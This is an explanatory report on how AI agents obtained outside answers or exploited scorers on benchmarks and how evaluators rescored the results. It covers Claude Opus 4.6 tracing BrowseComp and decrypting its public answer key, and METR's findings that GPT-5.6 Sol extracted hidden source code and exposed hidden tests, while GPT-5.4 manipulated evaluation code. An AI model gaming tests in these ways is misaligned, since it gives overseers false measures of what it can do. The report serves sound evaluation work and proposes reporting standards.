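In March 2026, Anthropic used reruns to correct a published score. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had reported 86.81% on BrowseComp for a setup in which one agent coordinated several others that searched the web. An improved detector flagged 11 of the 1,266 problems. The agents still answered 8 of them correctly in the reruns described earlier, so Anthropic removed credit for the other three, which lowered the score to 86.57%.

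Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted its answers on two problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. It started with ordinary research, using about 30 million tokens in one case. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to treat the question as a possible benchmark item because it was so oddly specific. It checked known benchmarks one by one until it reached BrowseComp, then found the decryption key in public code and the encrypted answers on Hugging Face. It submitted one decrypted answer directly and confirmed the other with a normal web search first.

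The model tried the same approach on 16 more problems but ran into technical obstacles, such as pages that required a login. In four cases, it abandoned its research to search for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer. If it would otherwise have solved all four, these attempts lowered its score by 0.3 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.24 points that Anthropic's correction removed. It probably would not have solved all four, though, because it usually turned to the benchmark only when its research was going badly.

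Anthropic found unintended solutions on 0.87% of problems (11) with several agents and 0.24% (3) with one. Several agents may run more searches and so have more chances to find a leak. But the counts are small, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

Anthropic scored the two setups by different rules. It marked the single agent's three cases as incorrect without rerunning them, which lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The multi-agent setup's published lead is therefore 2.8 points. If Anthropic had also counted all 11 multi-agent cases as failures, the multi-agent score would have been 85.94% and the lead 2.2 points. Excluding those 11 problems would have given a multi-agent score of 86.69%. Either choice would have changed the multi-agent score by less than a point because so few problems were affected.

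The card also reports Humanity's Last Exam, where Anthropic again counts confirmed cases as failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads every transcript and flags any in which the model seems to have retrieved an answer from a page about the benchmark, and people then check the flagged transcripts. An improved version of this process found three cases that the original had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Anthropic publishes its list of blocked sites, but its account of the process doesn't include the reviewer's error rates. Since better detectors twice found cases that earlier ones had missed, the corrected scores may still include some copied answers. This is especially likely for the other single-agent BrowseComp configurations, because Anthropic rechecked only the one with the highest score.

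flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a blog post, objects that "decrypted" makes the model's achievement sound greater than it was. The key was in the same public file as the encrypted answers, so the encryption did little more than hide the answers from search engines. The model also broke no rule. Anthropic doesn't classify the behaviour as a security problem, because it had placed no restrictions on the model's searches, but it is concerned about how far a model might go to complete a task.

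The objection is a fair criticism of the benchmark's protection and of the language used to describe the model. It doesn't affect the scoring, since the model copied the answers either way. The failed attempts suggest that requiring a login protects answers better than using a published key, because the model got past the key but was stopped by a login requirement.

### Why METR's estimates moved so much more

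The treatment of cheating changed the result much more in METR's tests of OpenAI models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each of more than a hundred software tasks six times. It uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide their scores. By default, METR counts cheating as failure.

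METR finds an agent's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and taking the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Cheating on long tasks can change the horizon a lot, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the tests include only 2-hour and 16-hour tasks, and the agent passes 80% of the 2-hour ones. If the logarithm of its odds of success falls linearly as the logarithm of task length rises, the horizon depends on its success rate on the 16-hour tasks as follows.

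| Pass rate on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10 hours |
| 60% | 38 hours |
| 70% | about 420 hours |

Counting enough copied runs as passes to raise the pass rate from 40% to 70% would make the horizon 42 times as long. The curve would become so flat that it would cross 50% far beyond the longest task in the test. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities METR tracks were also getting harder to measure.

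The table shows how the treatment of cheating changed METR's estimates for two OpenAI models. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Cheating counted as failure | Cheating runs discarded | Cheating counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | – | 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours (5–40) | 71 hours (13–11,400) | over 270 hours |

The GPT-5.4 figures are less certain than those for Sol. They come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report based on results that an unnamed observer shared. Smith gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 would be far behind it under METR's usual rule and slightly ahead if cheating counted as success.

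METR published the Sol figures but didn't consider any of them robust. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval for the resulting estimate stretches from 13 hours to more than a year. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule. Counting cheating as success would have put it far ahead of both.

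Only some of this cheating involved outside answers. In one task, Sol got one by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, which is closer to exploiting the scorer. METR doesn't say how many runs were of each kind. Smith describes GPT-5.4's cheating as manipulation of the evaluation code, which also exploits the scorer.

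The gaps in the table therefore don't measure how much outside answers inflate a time horizon. They also show that a rerun alone isn't always enough to correct a score. On BrowseComp, Anthropic could block the leaked pages and try again, but METR would have had to repair the faulty tasks and scorers before a rerun could produce a meaningful score.

### What a report should state

A reader needs enough information to rescore the result under a different rule. For the 200-task example, a report could give these details, with 95% intervals for the error rates.

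| Item | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| Network access | Open internet, except for a published list of blocked sites |
| Rules | The full prompt, which forbids later releases of the software and discussions of the bug |
| Detectors | An address search and two AI reviewers, with their versions, instructions and thresholds, applied to all 200 runs |
| Error rates | Caught 32 of 40 known cases (80%, interval 64–91%) and flagged 6 of 300 honest runs (2%, interval 0.7–4.3%) |
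| Flagged and confirmed runs | 19 flagged and 15 confirmed as attempts to get an outside answer, of which 10 obtained one and passed |
| Scores | 65.0% before review, 60.0% with copied runs counted as failures, and 63.0% with reruns |
| Transcripts | Those for 20 tasks chosen at random before the runs, with the rest available to an independent auditor |

Readers need the prompt because its wording can change how often a model cheats.

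The description of the detector should explain what each score means. For example, in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, an AI judge read all 1,300 runs and gave each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means honest work, and about 0.3 marks the first step towards an exploit, such as reading a solution file. A score of 0.85 or more means that the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass of the scorer. On this scale, a reader who looked only at the highest scores could miss an agent that copied a solution, because the code it submitted may contain no bypass.

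An evaluator should publish the cheating rate as well as the corrected score. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests agents on text-based games with built-in loopholes, reports both a hack rate and a hack-free win rate. If two agents each win 60% of games honestly, but one never cheats and the other cheats in every game it would have lost, they have the same hack-free win rate but different hack rates.

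The report must also define the cheating rate. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, it is the share of game sequences with at least one hack, so a long sequence with one hack counts the same as one with a hack in every game. An evaluator who runs each task several times can likewise count either the runs or the tasks in which the agent cheated. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of cheating in each run and attempts each task six times, it will cheat at least once on about 26% of tasks. A reader who compares one evaluator's 5% with another's 26% would wrongly conclude that the second agent cheats more often.

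Evaluators should count outside answers and exploits of the scorer separately, because they need different fixes. If an evaluator found no outside answers, the report should give the number of runs checked, so that readers can tell a clean result from an unchecked one. When a better detector changes an old score, the evaluator should publish both scores with the date and the reason, as Anthropic did in its system card.

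Readers who want to dispute a verdict will need the transcripts of the confirmed cases most, and the evaluator can release them once the tasks are no longer in use.
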